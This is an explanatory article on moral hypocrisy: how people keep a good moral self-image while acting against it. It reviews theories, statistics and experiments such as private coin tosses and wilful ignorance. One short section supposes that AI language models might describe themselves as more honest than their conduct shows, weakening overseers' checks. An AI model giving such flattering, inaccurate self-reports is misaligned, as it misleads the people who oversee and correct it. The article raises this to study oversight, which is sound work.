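# Moral hypocrisy: how people keep a good moral self-image while acting against it, and whether AI systems could do the same

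## What a gap between moral self-image and conduct is, and how it is measured

Moral self-image is how good, fair or honest a person believes they are. It often doesn't match how they act, and the mismatch can last for years. Psychologists have studied this mismatch in laboratory experiments, surveys and recordings of daily life, mostly calling it moral hypocrisy, while philosophers have argued about which mismatches deserve that name. Researchers have recently begun studying it in AI language models, which can describe their own values when asked.

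Suppose a sales manager, Marta, thinks of herself as honest. About once a month she travels for work, and each time she adds a small false item to her expense claim, such as a taxi she did not take or a dinner with a friend that she enters as a client dinner. Her belief that she is honest is her moral self-image, and her false claims are her conduct. She has the receipts and could add up the difference in ten minutes. If she keeps padding her claims and still thinks of herself as honest, she has a *stable gap*, a difference between moral self-image and conduct that persists even though evidence of the conduct is available.

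The condition about evidence separates Marta from a colleague who overclaims because her software converts currencies wrongly. The colleague has no reason to suspect the mistake and should stop making it once someone shows her the figures. Marta already has the figures, and she may know the exact amount of each false entry without counting it as dishonesty. The paper *This Examined Life* defines self-knowledge as the degree to which people's views of themselves correspond to what they are actually like. On that definition, Marta can remember her claims perfectly and still lack self-knowledge about her honesty.

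### Three things people call hypocrisy

Marta's colleagues would probably call her a hypocrite if they found out. They could mean that she says one thing and does another, since she tells every new hire that the firm runs on trust. They could mean that she judges others more harshly than herself, since she reported a trainee last year for the same trick. Or they could mean that she wants to look honest, to them or to herself, while avoiding the cost of being honest, which for her is perhaps forty euros a month.

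*From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) sorts the scholarly definitions into nearly the same groups: plain inconsistency, double standards, and insincerity, meaning professing values more virtuous than one's own. The idea of avoiding the sacrifices morality requires comes from research on motives. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* contrasts wanting to be moral ("moral integrity") with wanting only to appear moral while, if possible, avoiding those sacrifices ("moral hypocrisy"). It also describes "overpowered integrity", in which people set out to be moral but drop the intention once they see what they would have to give up. Hypocrisy and overpowered integrity can lead to the same padded claim, so the claim alone isn't enough to identify the motive.

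Ordinary speakers do not treat the three meanings as equal. In *Hypocrisy*, Alicke, Gordon and Rose gave 959 psychology students short stories and asked whether the person in each was hypocritical. In one story, John believes that cheating on tests is wrong but routinely cheats. When he kept his view to himself, 48.1 percent of readers called him a hypocrite. When he still said nothing but secretly looked down on other cheaters, 91.2 percent did. The students all attended one American university, and the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, but a 43-point difference is fairly robust. People can also seem hypocritical without being insincere. In another story, a father with a tattoo forbids his daughter to get one, and 74.7 percent of readers called him a hypocrite. As Effron and colleagues remark, few would doubt that such a parent means it.

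They propose that people see hypocrisy when someone claims a moral benefit without having earned it. These benefits include trust, the right to judge others, and feeling virtuous. Feeling virtuous requires no audience, so on this account Marta can be a hypocrite even when she is alone in her kitchen.

According to *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, experimenters have measured hypocrisy either by whether people make a choice that they themselves judge to be wrong, or by whether they judge another person more harshly than themselves for the same act. Papers label these inconsistently. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* uses "interpersonal" hypocrisy for double standards and "intrapersonal" hypocrisy for saying one thing and doing another, while *Effects of the Presence and Behavior of In-Group and Out-Group Strangers* uses the two words the other way round, so plain descriptions are safer. The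 term *moral hypocrisy* is best kept for wanting to appear moral, to others or to oneself, while avoiding the sacrifices that morality requires, and for judging oneself by a softer standard than others, not for a mismatch between words and deeds alone.

### Gaps that are not hypocrisy

People who break their own standards out of weakness are not always seen as hypocrites. In another of the stories by Alicke and colleagues, an anti-drug campaigner with a severe back injury resists painkillers for a long time, gives in one day and never takes them again. Only 11.9 percent called her a hypocrite, compared with 45.5 percent if she became addicted and 91.8 percent if she had no pain and took the pills repeatedly because she liked them. But 83.2 percent called a priest a hypocrite when he preached against adultery, resisted for months and then slept with a married woman once.

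People who act against their morals out of weakness usually know they have failed and think a little less of themselves, which narrows the gap between self-image and conduct. But some keep their good self-image. The philosophical paper *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* describes an evangelical preacher who condemns homosexual sex, cannot stop having it, and feels real guilt each time. He never dwells on the guilt, because he would then lose his sense of himself as pious, and he goes on blaming others. Weakness explains his acts, but not how he still sees himself as pious.

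Ignorance is a clearer excuse. The same paper has a character, Fritz, who condemns parents for gambling with large sums and then sends $25,000 to an emailer posing as an Iraqi prince. Fritz is inconsistent and foolish, but he does not see the payment as a gamble. According to the paper, hypocritical inconsistency springs from one of four vices (pretentiousness, self-righteousness, complacency, partiality), and gullibility is not one of them. Ignorance excuses less when a person works to keep it. A mother who normally believes credible accusers demands far more proof when the accused is her son, and she deletes the articles a friend sends her on the subject without opening them. She lacks the arguments in them only because she deleted them, which comes very close to the condition in the definition of a stable gap.

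People also disagree about which moral standard to apply. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, point out that researchers who fix the criteria in advance, for instance by counting meat-eating and charitable donations, will score a person against rules that the person may reject. A man who eats meat, sees nothing wrong in it and thinks well of himself has a gap only by the researchers' standard. Researchers can also misjudge conduct when they and the participant share a standard. Many studies treat keeping a cash bonus instead of donating it as selfish, but Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a finding that 47 percent of online workers gave financial need as their main motive for keeping it. If everyone at Marta's firm, including the accountant, regards a padded claim as part of the salary, she may not be breaking her own standard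 either. One rough test is whether she would be willing to write "taxi not taken" on the form.

### Level and rank

The claim that people think they are better than they are can mean two things, and researchers need to distinguish them. People may rate themselves higher than their conduct warrants, which is a gap in level. Or the people who rate themselves highest may not be the ones who act best, which is a gap in rank. Either gap can exist without the other. For example, suppose an auditor counts how many of each of five employees' last ten expense claims were accurate, and each employee estimates their own number. The table gives two possible sets of estimates.

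| | Accurate claims (of 10) | Own estimate, version A | Own estimate, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Bruno | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Dmitri | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Ewa | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Correlation with conduct | | 1 | 0 |

The correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. In version A everyone overestimates by three, so the estimates are much too high but still rank people in the right order. Adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, as *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* notes of personality ratings. In version B the group is right on average because individual errors cancel out, but the estimates carry no information about who files honest claims.

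An employer facing version A could subtract three from each self-rating and use the results to decide whom to hire. In version B the self-ratings are useless for hiring, even though a survey that reported only averages would show no gap. People also often make the opposite mistake of treating an average gap as evidence that self-ratings are uninformative. Finding that nearly everybody thinks they are more honest than average doesn't show whether people who rate themselves higher act better than those who rate themselves lower.

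Real data usually fall between the extremes. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* gives a correlation of .33 between people's estimates of their own intelligence and their measured scores. The correlation may be lower for morality, which is much harder to test. Sun and Schwitzgebel suggest there may even be "rating inversions", where better people rate themselves lower, perhaps because they hold themselves to higher standards or notice more of their own faults. They cite a study in which prisoners rated themselves above the average community member on every prosocial trait in the study, including honesty, except obeying the law.

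### Getting the two measurements

The table unrealistically assumes an auditor and a common unit. Most questionnaires ask for something vaguer, such as a rating of how moral one is from 0 to 100. *The Moral Self-Image Scale* (Jordan, Leliveld and Tenbrunsel, 2015) measures self-image as a state that changes with what a person has recently done. Because self-image can change in this way, measuring it can alter what the person does next, as Jordan, Mullen and Leliveld acknowledge in *The intrapersonal level*. People may also answer partly to impress others. In *Being good to look good*, people who cared about their reputation showed stronger double standards the more moral they said they were, but the study could not fully separate sincere self-description from impression management.

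To measure conduct, researchers set up tasks in which people can cheat, record short samples of daily conversation, or look at bank and court records. These methods avoid self-flattery but cover very little of a person's behaviour, and someone who cheats in one laboratory game may behave well everywhere else. Noise in these measures also pushes the correlation between conduct and moral self-image towards zero, so an apparent gap in rank can be partly due to limited data. Ratings by friends and relatives draw on more of a person's life, but people tend to nominate friends who like them, and Sun and Schwitzgebel report that these ratings are even more favourable than people's ratings of themselves.

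### The statistical tools

An *effect size* expresses how large a difference is in a unit that can be compared across studies. The most common one, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average; *g* is *d* with a correction for small samples. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a finding that people who filled in a personality questionnaire for a job application scored higher than people who filled it in for research, by *d* = 0.50 on sincerity and 0.86 on fairness. If scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant claimed more sincerity than about 69 percent of the research group and more fairness than about 81 percent. These differences presumably reflect how applicants chose to describe themselves, since applying for a job is unlikely to make people more sincere or fair.

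A single study gives only an estimate. A 95 percent *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would catch the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If researchers split 76 people into two equal groups and find *d* = 0.50, the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.96, which is to say from almost nothing to a very large effect. With 610 people it runs from 0.34 to 0.66. The two sample sizes come from a real pair of studies on double standards, the original of 2007 and its repeat of 2024, which APS's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes. (Both split people into more than two groups, which widens the intervals.)

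By convention, a result is *statistically significant* if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when there is no effect. Journals prefer significant results, and researchers often leave the others unpublished. This *publication bias* inflates the average published effect. Suppose the true effect is *d* = 0.20 and many teams each test 76 people in two groups. A team that expects a positive effect gets a significant one only if its sample shows a *d* of about 0.46 or more. If only these results are published, every published estimate is more than double the true effect, even without any cheating.

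*Preregistration* means writing down the hypothesis and planned analysis, with a date stamp, before collecting data. It guards against analysis choices that favour the result the researchers hoped for. The 2024 repeat, for example, excluded "altruists", people who gave themselves the harder of two tasks, and a decision like that should not depend on how it changes the results. A *registered replication* repeats an earlier study using a method and analysis that the researchers made public before collecting data. When one fails, the original result may have been a fluke, or the effect may depend on something that changed, such as moving the study from a laboratory to the internet.

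A *meta-analysis* averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The .33 figure for intelligence is such an average, from 41 studies, and it conceals considerable variation. Some recent work finds .4 to .5 for numerical ability and close to zero for verbal ability. Pooling does not remove publication bias, so careful analysts estimate the missing results and report a corrected average, which can be much smaller.

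A *Bayes factor* can provide evidence that there is no effect, which a statistically non-significant result alone does not. It compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, so interpreting it requires knowing what both were. Suppose 20 people each toss a coin in private and win a prize by reporting heads. If everyone is honest, each person has a 50 percent chance of reporting heads. A rival hypothesis is that enough people lie to raise that chance to 80 percent. Sixteen reports of heads would be about 47 times as probable under the rival hypothesis as under honesty. Eleven reports would be about 22 times as probable under honesty. If the rival hypothesis instead put the chance at 60 percent, eleven reports would be about equally probable under both hypotheses.

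### Why the question extends to AI systems

An *overseer* is a person or system that checks an AI system's conduct and can correct it. One easily collected form of evidence is the system's *self-report*, the text that a language model produces when someone asks about its values, traits or behavior. Like a job applicant's answers to a questionnaire, this text may not match the conduct. If every model described itself as somewhat more honest than it is, overseers could discount all the descriptions by the same amount, as the employer could in version A of the table. If the models with the best descriptions were not the best behaved, the descriptions would not help overseers choose between them, and could do harm if overseers relaxed their checks because of them. It is an open question whether a language model has a self-image in the sense that Marta has one, but overseers can compare its descriptions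 with its choices without answering it. The looser term *self-model* refers to the beliefs that a system holds, or acts as if it holds, about its own values and behavior.

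## Theories of how the gap is kept open

Marta still believes she is honest, even though her receipts show otherwise. Psychologists and economists have proposed at least six explanations, and all of them fit her claim for a taxi she never took. The theories differ mainly in what they rule out, so it helps to ask what behavior would prove each one wrong.

### Wanting to look fair

The psychologist Daniel Batson distinguishes moral integrity, the motive to be fair, from moral hypocrisy, the motive only to look fair. Both lead to the same behaviour when fairness requires little sacrifice or when everyone can see the result. To separate them, he proposed using a fair procedure whose result stays private, such as a coin that someone tosses alone to decide who gets the better of two tasks. Being fair requires following the result, but tossing the coin is enough to look fair.

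If integrity drives people who toss a coin to decide who gets the worse task, about half of them should end up with it. If hypocrisy drives them, clearly fewer than half should, so an even split would have been strong evidence against Batson's view. In *Moral masquerades*, Batson (2008) reports little evidence of integrity and considerable evidence of hypocrisy across his experiments.

But someone who tosses a coin alone knows how it landed, so they need some self-deception to see themselves as fair. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways this could happen. People may misperceive what they did as moral, or they may avoid comparing it with their moral standards. The first two studies found that avoiding the comparison was important, and this doesn't require any false belief. Marta can know that she never took the taxi, and also know that claiming for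 such rides is dishonest, so long as she doesn't think about both at once. This explanation predicts that people who are forced to make the comparison will be less likely to cheat and still feel fair.

In a follow-up also titled *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen considered a more mundane explanation, that people in these experiments weren't thinking about fairness. They looked for evidence that those who falsified the toss didn't have social standards sufficiently in mind, and found none. This is compatible with the 1999 result, since people can have a standard in mind without comparing their own act with it.

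Philosophers have objected to the cynical reading. According to *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (2015), the same findings could show that people care so much about morality that they deceive themselves about their own motives. This seems right up to a point, because a person who cared nothing about being good would have no reason to fool themselves in private. Both sides can accept all the data but disagree about whether wanting to see oneself as good is a way of caring about goodness. One test would be to make people compare their behavior with their standards while also giving them an easy new excuse. Those who want to be fair should still act fairly, while those who want to look fair should take the excuse.

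### Cheating only a little

*The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) proposes a theory of self-concept maintenance. People want the money they could gain by cheating, but they also want to go on thinking of themselves as honest. Up to some amount they can have both, because they don't treat cheating on that scale as evidence about their character. Beyond it they would have to think less of themselves, so they stop. In the standard economic theory of crime, by contrast, people weigh what they could gain against the chance of getting caught and the punishment. If Marta's firm never checks receipts under a hundred euros, the standard theory predicts that she will claim ninety-nine on every trip. Self-concept maintenance can explain why she claims only about forty.

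How much people can cheat and still think of themselves as honest depends on how easily they can relabel the act and whether they are thinking about honesty at the time. An employee can tell herself that a false taxi claim makes up for a Sunday evening spent on a train, but she would find it hard to describe an invented hotel stay as anything except fraud. If she fills in her expense form at the end of a long day, without thinking about honesty, a line about it at the top of the page might stop her from claiming the taxi.

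These are nearly the same two routes that Batson and colleagues described in 1999. The newer theory adds that self-image limits how much people cheat, so raising the reward for each false item or removing every chance of discovery should make little difference. The theory would be wrong if people cheated to the maximum once they had complete privacy, if cheating rose steadily with the reward, or if reminders of honesty made no difference.

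Nobody observes the limit directly. Researchers infer it from where people stop, so almost any moderate amount of cheating looks like support for the theory. A low average can also hide a few people who cheat as much as possible among many who don't cheat at all, which isn't the pattern the theory describes. Experiments in which people report their own scores on a set of puzzles therefore have to show that many individuals cheat a little. The theory is also mainly about single acts. Marta's forty euros a month adds up to 4,800 over ten years, and it isn't obvious whether her limit applies to the month or to the total.

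### The self as an observer

Economists have a more formal theory in which people learn what they are like by watching what they do. Bodner and Prelec (2003) built the first model of this *self-signalling*, and Bénabou and Tirole developed it further. A choice then has two payoffs, the money and what the choice reveals:

payoff = money + w × (probability that I am a fair person, given what I did)

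*w* is the amount a person would pay to go from being certain that they are unfair to being certain that they are fair. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) gives several reasons why *w* might be above zero. A good opinion of oneself is pleasant, lets a person expect a better future, can help someone with weak willpower persevere, and makes it easier to convince others.

In *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, Grossman and van der Weele (2013) explain why people might need evidence about their own character. They describe a divided self, in which one part makes the decision and knows its motives while another part sees only the act. On one reading, the observer is the same person later on. In December, for example, Marta remembers that she filed a claim in March, but not what she was thinking at the time. The theory depends on this forgetting because, as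 Bénabou and Henkel point out, people learn nothing new from an act if they can recall exactly why they did it.

Suppose 100 people can each take an extra $1 at a stranger's expense. Sixty are fair types, who never take it when they can see the harm. Forty are selfish types, who care only about the money and their self-image. For all of them, *w* is $1.50.

When the harm is in plain view, taking the dollar identifies a person as selfish, so it is worth only the $1. Acting fairly earns no money, but it is worth $1.50 times the probability that someone who acts fairly is a fair type. If all forty selfish types acted fairly, that probability would be only 60 percent and acting fairly would be worth $0.90, so some would go back to taking the dollar. If none did, acting fairly would be worth $1.50 and all of them would want to switch. They become indifferent when fair types make up two-thirds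 of those acting fairly, because $1.50 × 2/3 = $1. The sixty fair types are two-thirds of ninety, so 90 people out of 100 act fairly, including thirty of the forty selfish types.

Now suppose that people learn about the harm only if they press a button, and that half of the fair types don't press it, perhaps because they are in a hurry or assume that all is well. These 30 people take the dollar without knowing about the harm. A selfish type who doesn't press the button also gets the dollar and can't be told apart from them. Even if all 40 selfish types do this, 30 of the 70 people who didn't look are fair types, so the probability that someone who didn't look is fair is 0.43. Not looking is then worth 1 + 1.5 × 0.43 = $1.64. Looking and then acting fairly is worth at most $1.50, and looking and then taking the dollar is worth $1. So no selfish type looks, and only 30 of the 100 people look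 and act fairly.

Fair conduct has fallen from 90 percent to 30 percent, but average self-image is unchanged. In plain view, ninety of every hundred people think there is a two-thirds chance that they are fair, and ten know that they are not, which averages 60 percent. With the button, thirty are certain that they are fair and seventy put the chance at 43 percent, which also averages 60 percent.

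The result depends on some fair types not pressing the button. If they all pressed it, not pressing it would expose a person as selfish, and the result would go back to 90. Every selfish type stays ignorant only when more than a third of the fair types don't look. The example also assumes that looking always reveals harm. If there were an even chance of finding none, about seven of the forty selfish types would look, because half the time they could keep the dollar with a clear conscience.

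Grossman and van der Weele prove more general versions of these points. In their model people differ by degrees in how much they care about others. A person's payoff is

a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ]

where *a* is 1 if the person does the good deed and 0 if not, *W* is the benefit to others, θ is how much the person cares about that benefit, and *c* is what the deed costs. *I* is 1 if the person finds out about the benefit and 0 if not, and *k* is the price of finding out. The last term is the weight on self-image, μ, times the person's best estimate of their own θ given what they did and knew. Some fairly decent people now choose ignorance without anyone having to assume it. If they learned that the deed would do good, they would feel obliged to pay for it, so they prefer not to learn. Those near the borderline can truthfully think that they would have done the right thing if they had known. That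 is why ignorance protects their self-image even though they know that they chose it. The ignorance only pays if the deed is likely enough to matter. The model also has a second solution in which self-image-conscious people don't stay ignorant, because ignorance itself looks bad, and Grossman and van der Weele leave it to experiments to show which one people settle on.

Self-signalling theory predicts that people will look at the information more often after choosing than before, because looking beforehand may commit them to giving up money, while looking afterwards is harmless. People who cared only about results would look more often beforehand, when the information could still affect their choice. The theory also predicts that some people will pay not to know. *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), the journal version of the paper, presents both patterns as ones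 that concern for one's reputation with others would not produce either. Grossman and van der Weele's experiments matched the predictions, although only a small minority paid. The timing prediction also needs the extra assumption that most people with nothing to hide are curious enough to look.

Self-signalling alone does not explain how a whole population could think too well of itself. People who draw correct conclusions from their own behaviour cannot overrate themselves on average, which is why both averages in the example equal the true share of fair types. For a population to overrate itself, its members must also take their own excuses at face value. Bénabou and Henkel think there is good evidence that people are at least partly naive in this way.

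### What a good deed buys

Moral licensing, acting less morally after having acted morally, has two competing explanations. Suppose Marta turned down an expensive gift from a supplier last month and now overstates a taxi fare on her expenses. On the *moral credits* account, refusing the gift earned her moral credit. She knows that the false claim is wrong but feels that the credit makes up for it. On the *moral credentials* account, which goes back to *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001), refusing the gift showed her that she is honest, so she sees the false claim as something other than dishonesty, such as rounding up.

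The theories of moral credits and moral credentials make different predictions about someone who refuses a gift and later makes a false claim. If refusing the gift earned her credits, she should rate the claim as wrong as ever. If it gave her credentials, she should rate it as less wrong than she would have before. Credits also run out, so a second false claim should be harder to make than the first, whereas credentials should last. Credentials apply only to acts that are open to interpretation, so they could not explain a good deed freeing people to do something blatantly wrong that they still called wrong. If good deeds excused only ambiguous acts, and did so repeatedly without wearing off, that would count against credits. If good deeds didn't make later wrongdoing easier at all, neither theory would have anything to explain.

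The credits account also implies moral cleansing, in which people try to make up for a wrong because it has overdrawn their moral credit. Bénabou and Henkel explain both licensing and cleansing with a self-image framework that treats a person's record of good and bad deeds as a kind of capital. But the same framework allows for escalating commitment, where a good record makes people invest further in being good. Because it can predict either licensing or escalating commitment after good deeds, the framework is hard to refute unless it specifies beforehand when to expect each.

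### Excuses that come first

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that most people behave decently because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. That expectation restrains them only when something activates it, and people can prevent this through what he called *moral disengagement*. He listed eight ways to do this, and Marta could use all of them for one taxi fare. She could justify it (she is owed for unpaid overtime), give it a milder name (an adjustment), or compare it with something worse (the directors fly business class). She could put the responsibility on her boss, who told everyone not to be stingy with expenses, or spread it over the whole team. She could tell herself that the firm will never miss forty euros. She could think of the firm as a machine that nobody can wrong, or decide that it brought this on itself by freezing her pay.

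Several of Bandura's mechanisms amount to relabelling, but he didn't limit them to small wrongs and applied the theory to atrocities. Grossman and van der Weele cite the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who wrote that he asked no questions about the extermination camps because he "did not want to know what was happening there". Historians have disputed that Speer was ignorant, and he had good reason to claim he was. But if people can take part in very large wrongs and still feel decent, the limit in self-concept maintenance cannot hold in general.

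If moral disengagement removes a restraint, as Bandura's theory holds, the excuse has to come before the act. People who readily accept such excuses should go on to behave worse than others with the same past record, and taking an excuse away should improve their conduct. The theory would be weakened if excuses appeared only after the act and blocking them did not change behavior, because they would then be rationalizations of conduct that had some other cause.

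### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that self-deception evolved because it makes people better liars. He and the psychologist William von Hippel set out the full argument in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). Because deception can benefit the deceiver, others have learned to detect it. Liars give themselves away because they are nervous, have to suppress what they know, and must work to keep a false story straight. Someone who believes the story avoids these problems and can plead an honest mistake if found out. People therefore search for, interpret and remember information in ways that lead them to believe what they want others to believe. On this theory, Marta's conviction that she is honest makes her more convincing when she tells new hires that the firm runs on trust.

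The obvious objection is that people are poor lie detectors. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, found that people correctly told lies from truths 54 percent of the time across about 200 studies, when guessing would give 50 percent. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most of these studies used strangers with little at stake and no chance to ask questions, unlike the small groups in which humans evolved.

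The theory predicts that people will bias their beliefs more when they have someone to persuade, and that those who do so will be more persuasive. If either prediction turned out to be false, little of the theory would remain. Finding that people also flatter themselves when alone would not refute it, because a habit that evolved for use on others could easily continue in private.

### Who has to be convinced, and what the record does

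Von Hippel and Trivers's theory requires an audience, at least in the evolutionary past. In Batson's, hypocrites may be trying to look moral to others, to themselves or to both. The remaining theories require only the self, although the self-signalling formula works just as well with an outside observer. This makes concern for self-image hard to separate from concern for how others see us, even in anonymous experiments. In one of Grossman and van der Weele's experiments, three people who had knowingly chosen the selfish option later told the experimenter that they had not known about the harm.

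The theories also differ on what happens when people see their own record.

| Theory | Whom the person has to convince | Prediction when the person sees their own record |
|---|---|---|
| Moral hypocrisy | Others, oneself or both | Fairer conduct if the standard appears next to the record; otherwise a new way of seeming fair |
| Self-concept maintenance | Oneself | Little change from a list of small items; less cheating, or a lower self-image, once the total is too big to relabel |
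| Self-signalling | Oneself | Avoidance of the record; worse conduct if it leaves little doubt that the person is selfish |
| Moral credits | Oneself | A lapse after a good record, amends after a bad one |
| Moral credentials | Mainly oneself | A kinder reading of the doubtful entries if there are good ones beside them |
| Moral disengagement | Oneself | New excuses, and better conduct only if those fail |
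| Self-deception to deceive others | Others | Little change while nobody else has the record; a more accurate self-image once others do |

The theories conflict most clearly over how people respond to a bad moral record. The moral-account theory predicts that they will try to make amends. Self-signalling, at least in the simple version above, predicts the reverse, because a fair act is worth less to people who already have good reason to think they are selfish. Suppose that only 20 of every 100 people with a certain record are fair types, instead of 60. With the harm in plain view, fair types must still make up two-thirds of those who act fairly, so only 10 of the 80 selfish types do so, or one in eight instead of three in four. Showing people the harm that their next choice would cause should therefore improve their conduct, while showing them proof of their past selfishness could make it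 worse.

The theories also differ on whether an audience matters. Suppose Marta's firm sends her a yearly statement with the doubtful claims marked. If the accountant also gets a copy, Marta will probably claim less whichever theory is right, because she might lose her job. Researchers would therefore learn little about the theories from her conduct and would have to measure her self-image instead. The theories that don't require an audience predict that the accountant's copy makes no difference to how honest Marta thinks she is. Von Hippel and Trivers's theory predicts that it does, because she can no longer persuade the accountant of something the statement contradicts.

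## Experiments on fair procedures used unfairly

Batson and his colleagues first used the private coin toss in experiments with raffle tickets. In three small studies, a total of 80 female undergraduates each had to assign two tasks, one to herself and one to another student. One task offered a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The researchers told each participant that the other student would not know anyone had chosen, that the two of them would never meet, and that she could decide alone behind a closed door.

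### Nine out of ten

In the first study of *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997), nobody mentioned morality, and 16 of 20 students took the better task. Afterwards, only one of the twenty said that taking it was the moral choice. In the next study, the researchers gave each student a coin in a sealed wrapper and told her that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance. Ten of the twenty tossed the coin, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task.

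If all ten had tossed once and obeyed the result, the chance of nine or more wins would have been about 1.1 percent, because only 11 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of wins and losses contain that many. Some of them almost certainly cheated. A fair coin would have given about five of them the better task anyway, so the best guess is that four of the five who lost cheated, not nine of the ten, though we can't tell which four.

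Offering a coin did not make the outcome fairer. Nine of the ten students who tossed it took the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't, so 18 of 20 took it, compared with 16 of 20 when there was no coin. The coin did change how they rated themselves. On a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), those who had tossed and taken the better task rated their decision 7.11 on average, while those who hadn't tossed rated theirs 3.56. The philosophical paper *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, which reviews the whole series of experiments, adds that 80 percent used the coin when they expected the other participant to learn how the tasks had been assigned. The person choosing still took the better task about as often as before.

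### Honest winners and watched losers

The average of 7.11 could be high even if the cheats gave themselves low marks, because about five of the nine had probably won fairly and had good reason to rate themselves highly.

Batson and colleagues tested this in 2002. They labelled the two sides of the coin so that nobody could be confused about what heads meant, and they secretly watched through a tiny opening in the paper covering a window. Students who tossed, lost and took the better task anyway rated their decision 5.56, while students who took it without tossing rated theirs 3.89, so the innocent explanation can't account for the whole difference. It may account for some of it, because 5.56 is well below the earlier average of 7.11, which suggests that honest winners had pulled that average up. The 5.56 rating is also barely above the middle of the scale. These students seem to have thought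 that overriding a coin was more respectable than ignoring it, but not admirable.

Questionnaires about personal moral responsibility had failed to predict who would be fair. Honest winners might have hidden a link between the scores and fairness, but when the same check separated them out, the questionnaires still did not predict fairness.

Another experiment in the series let participants have the experimenter toss the coin, so that they could not fudge the result. Of those who decided to use a coin, 80 percent chose this option. Pure hypocrisy is hard to reconcile with that choice, because someone who only wants to look fair should prefer to toss the coin themselves. That share dropped to 25 percent when the researchers added that poor performance on the dull task would bring mild electric shocks, and half of the participants then took the better task without using a coin. Batson interprets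 this as overpowered integrity rather than hypocrisy.

*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three later studies, with 256 participants, that point the other way. They used the *dictator game*, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. People were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. The paper takes this as a sign that hypocrites don't deceive themselves. If that is right, some of the people in these experiments had no inflated moral self-image, because they knew they were cheating and described themselves flatteringly anyway.

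### Larger samples

Groups of ten and twenty are too small to show how common any of this is. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three online versions with 1,151 Americans, who divided a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task between themselves and a partner. In two versions, people tossed their own coin at home. In the other, a supposedly random computer draw always gave them the long task, so anyone who then started the short one had certainly cheated.

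| Study | Used the coin or computer | Of those, took the better task | Share of losers who took it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batson, 1997 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 10 | about 80% (estimate) |
| Dong and colleagues, own coin | 101 of 218 | 69 of 101 | about 37% (estimate) |
| Dong and colleagues, computer | 236 of 326 | 205 of 233 | 88% (observed) |
| Dong and colleagues, own coin, preregistered | 242 of 607 | 168 of 242 | about 39% (estimate) |

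The basic result holds, but the rate of cheating more than doubles from one version to another, so no single figure describes how often people override a fair procedure. People cheated most with the computer, where they had the least privacy. This may be because the researchers pointed out that participants would have to start their assigned task by hand, which made the opportunity to cheat obvious, or because a result on a screen is easier to disbelieve than one's own coin flip.

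The studies were mainly meant to test *self-enhancement*, the motive to keep a good opinion of oneself. In the preregistered study, the researchers gave half of the participants a fake personality result that rated them more moral than roughly nine in ten people, and told the rest that they were about average. In the flattered group, 51.2 percent chose either the coin or the long task, compared with 43.1 percent of the others. Among those who tossed the coin, flattery made no detectable difference to the outcome they reported. Dong and colleagues conclude that feeling morally superior makes people want to appear moral without making them more honest in private.

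The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The fake result hardly changed people's opinion of themselves (from 4.96 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale, short of statistical significance). Only 242 people tossed the coin, so the data are compatible with anything from flattery cutting the odds of an honest-looking result by about 40 percent to raising them by about 75 percent. The pattern was similar for *moral identity centrality*, how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. People who scored higher on it were more likely to make the fairer-looking first choice, but they were more likely to be honest afterwards only in the computer version, where people may have suspected that the researchers could see.

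### Choosing not to know

Someone who overrides a coin flip has to ignore a result she has just seen. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, gave people an easier way to act selfishly. In their basic dictator game, a person could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. Fourteen of 19 people (74 percent) chose the even split.

In another version, the person choosing still got $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but a random draw decided which option gave the stranger $1 and which gave $5. People could click a button to find out, for free, but 14 of the 32 didn't. In the 16 cases where the payoffs matched the basic game, only 6 people (38 percent) chose the even split. This is the same kind of button as in the worked example of self-signalling, and it had the predicted effect on conduct.

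Participants may have been trying to look good to the experimenter. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) repeated the experiment double-blind, so that the experimenters could not connect choices with people, and confirmed the finding. If participants were still trying to look good to anyone, it was mostly to themselves.

Estimates of the effect have shrunk since the first study, as one would expect given that its crucial group had 16 people. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 56 treatment effects from 6,531 participants, found that 40 percent avoided easily available information. When people could avoid the information, generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when they were simply given it, compared with a drop of about 36 points in the original experiment. The 40 percent is probably a poor measure of bad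 faith, since it includes people who were bored or in a hurry, or who would have taken the $6 anyway. The 15.6 points are closer to the share of people whose fairness depended on being told.

### Judging oneself and one's own side

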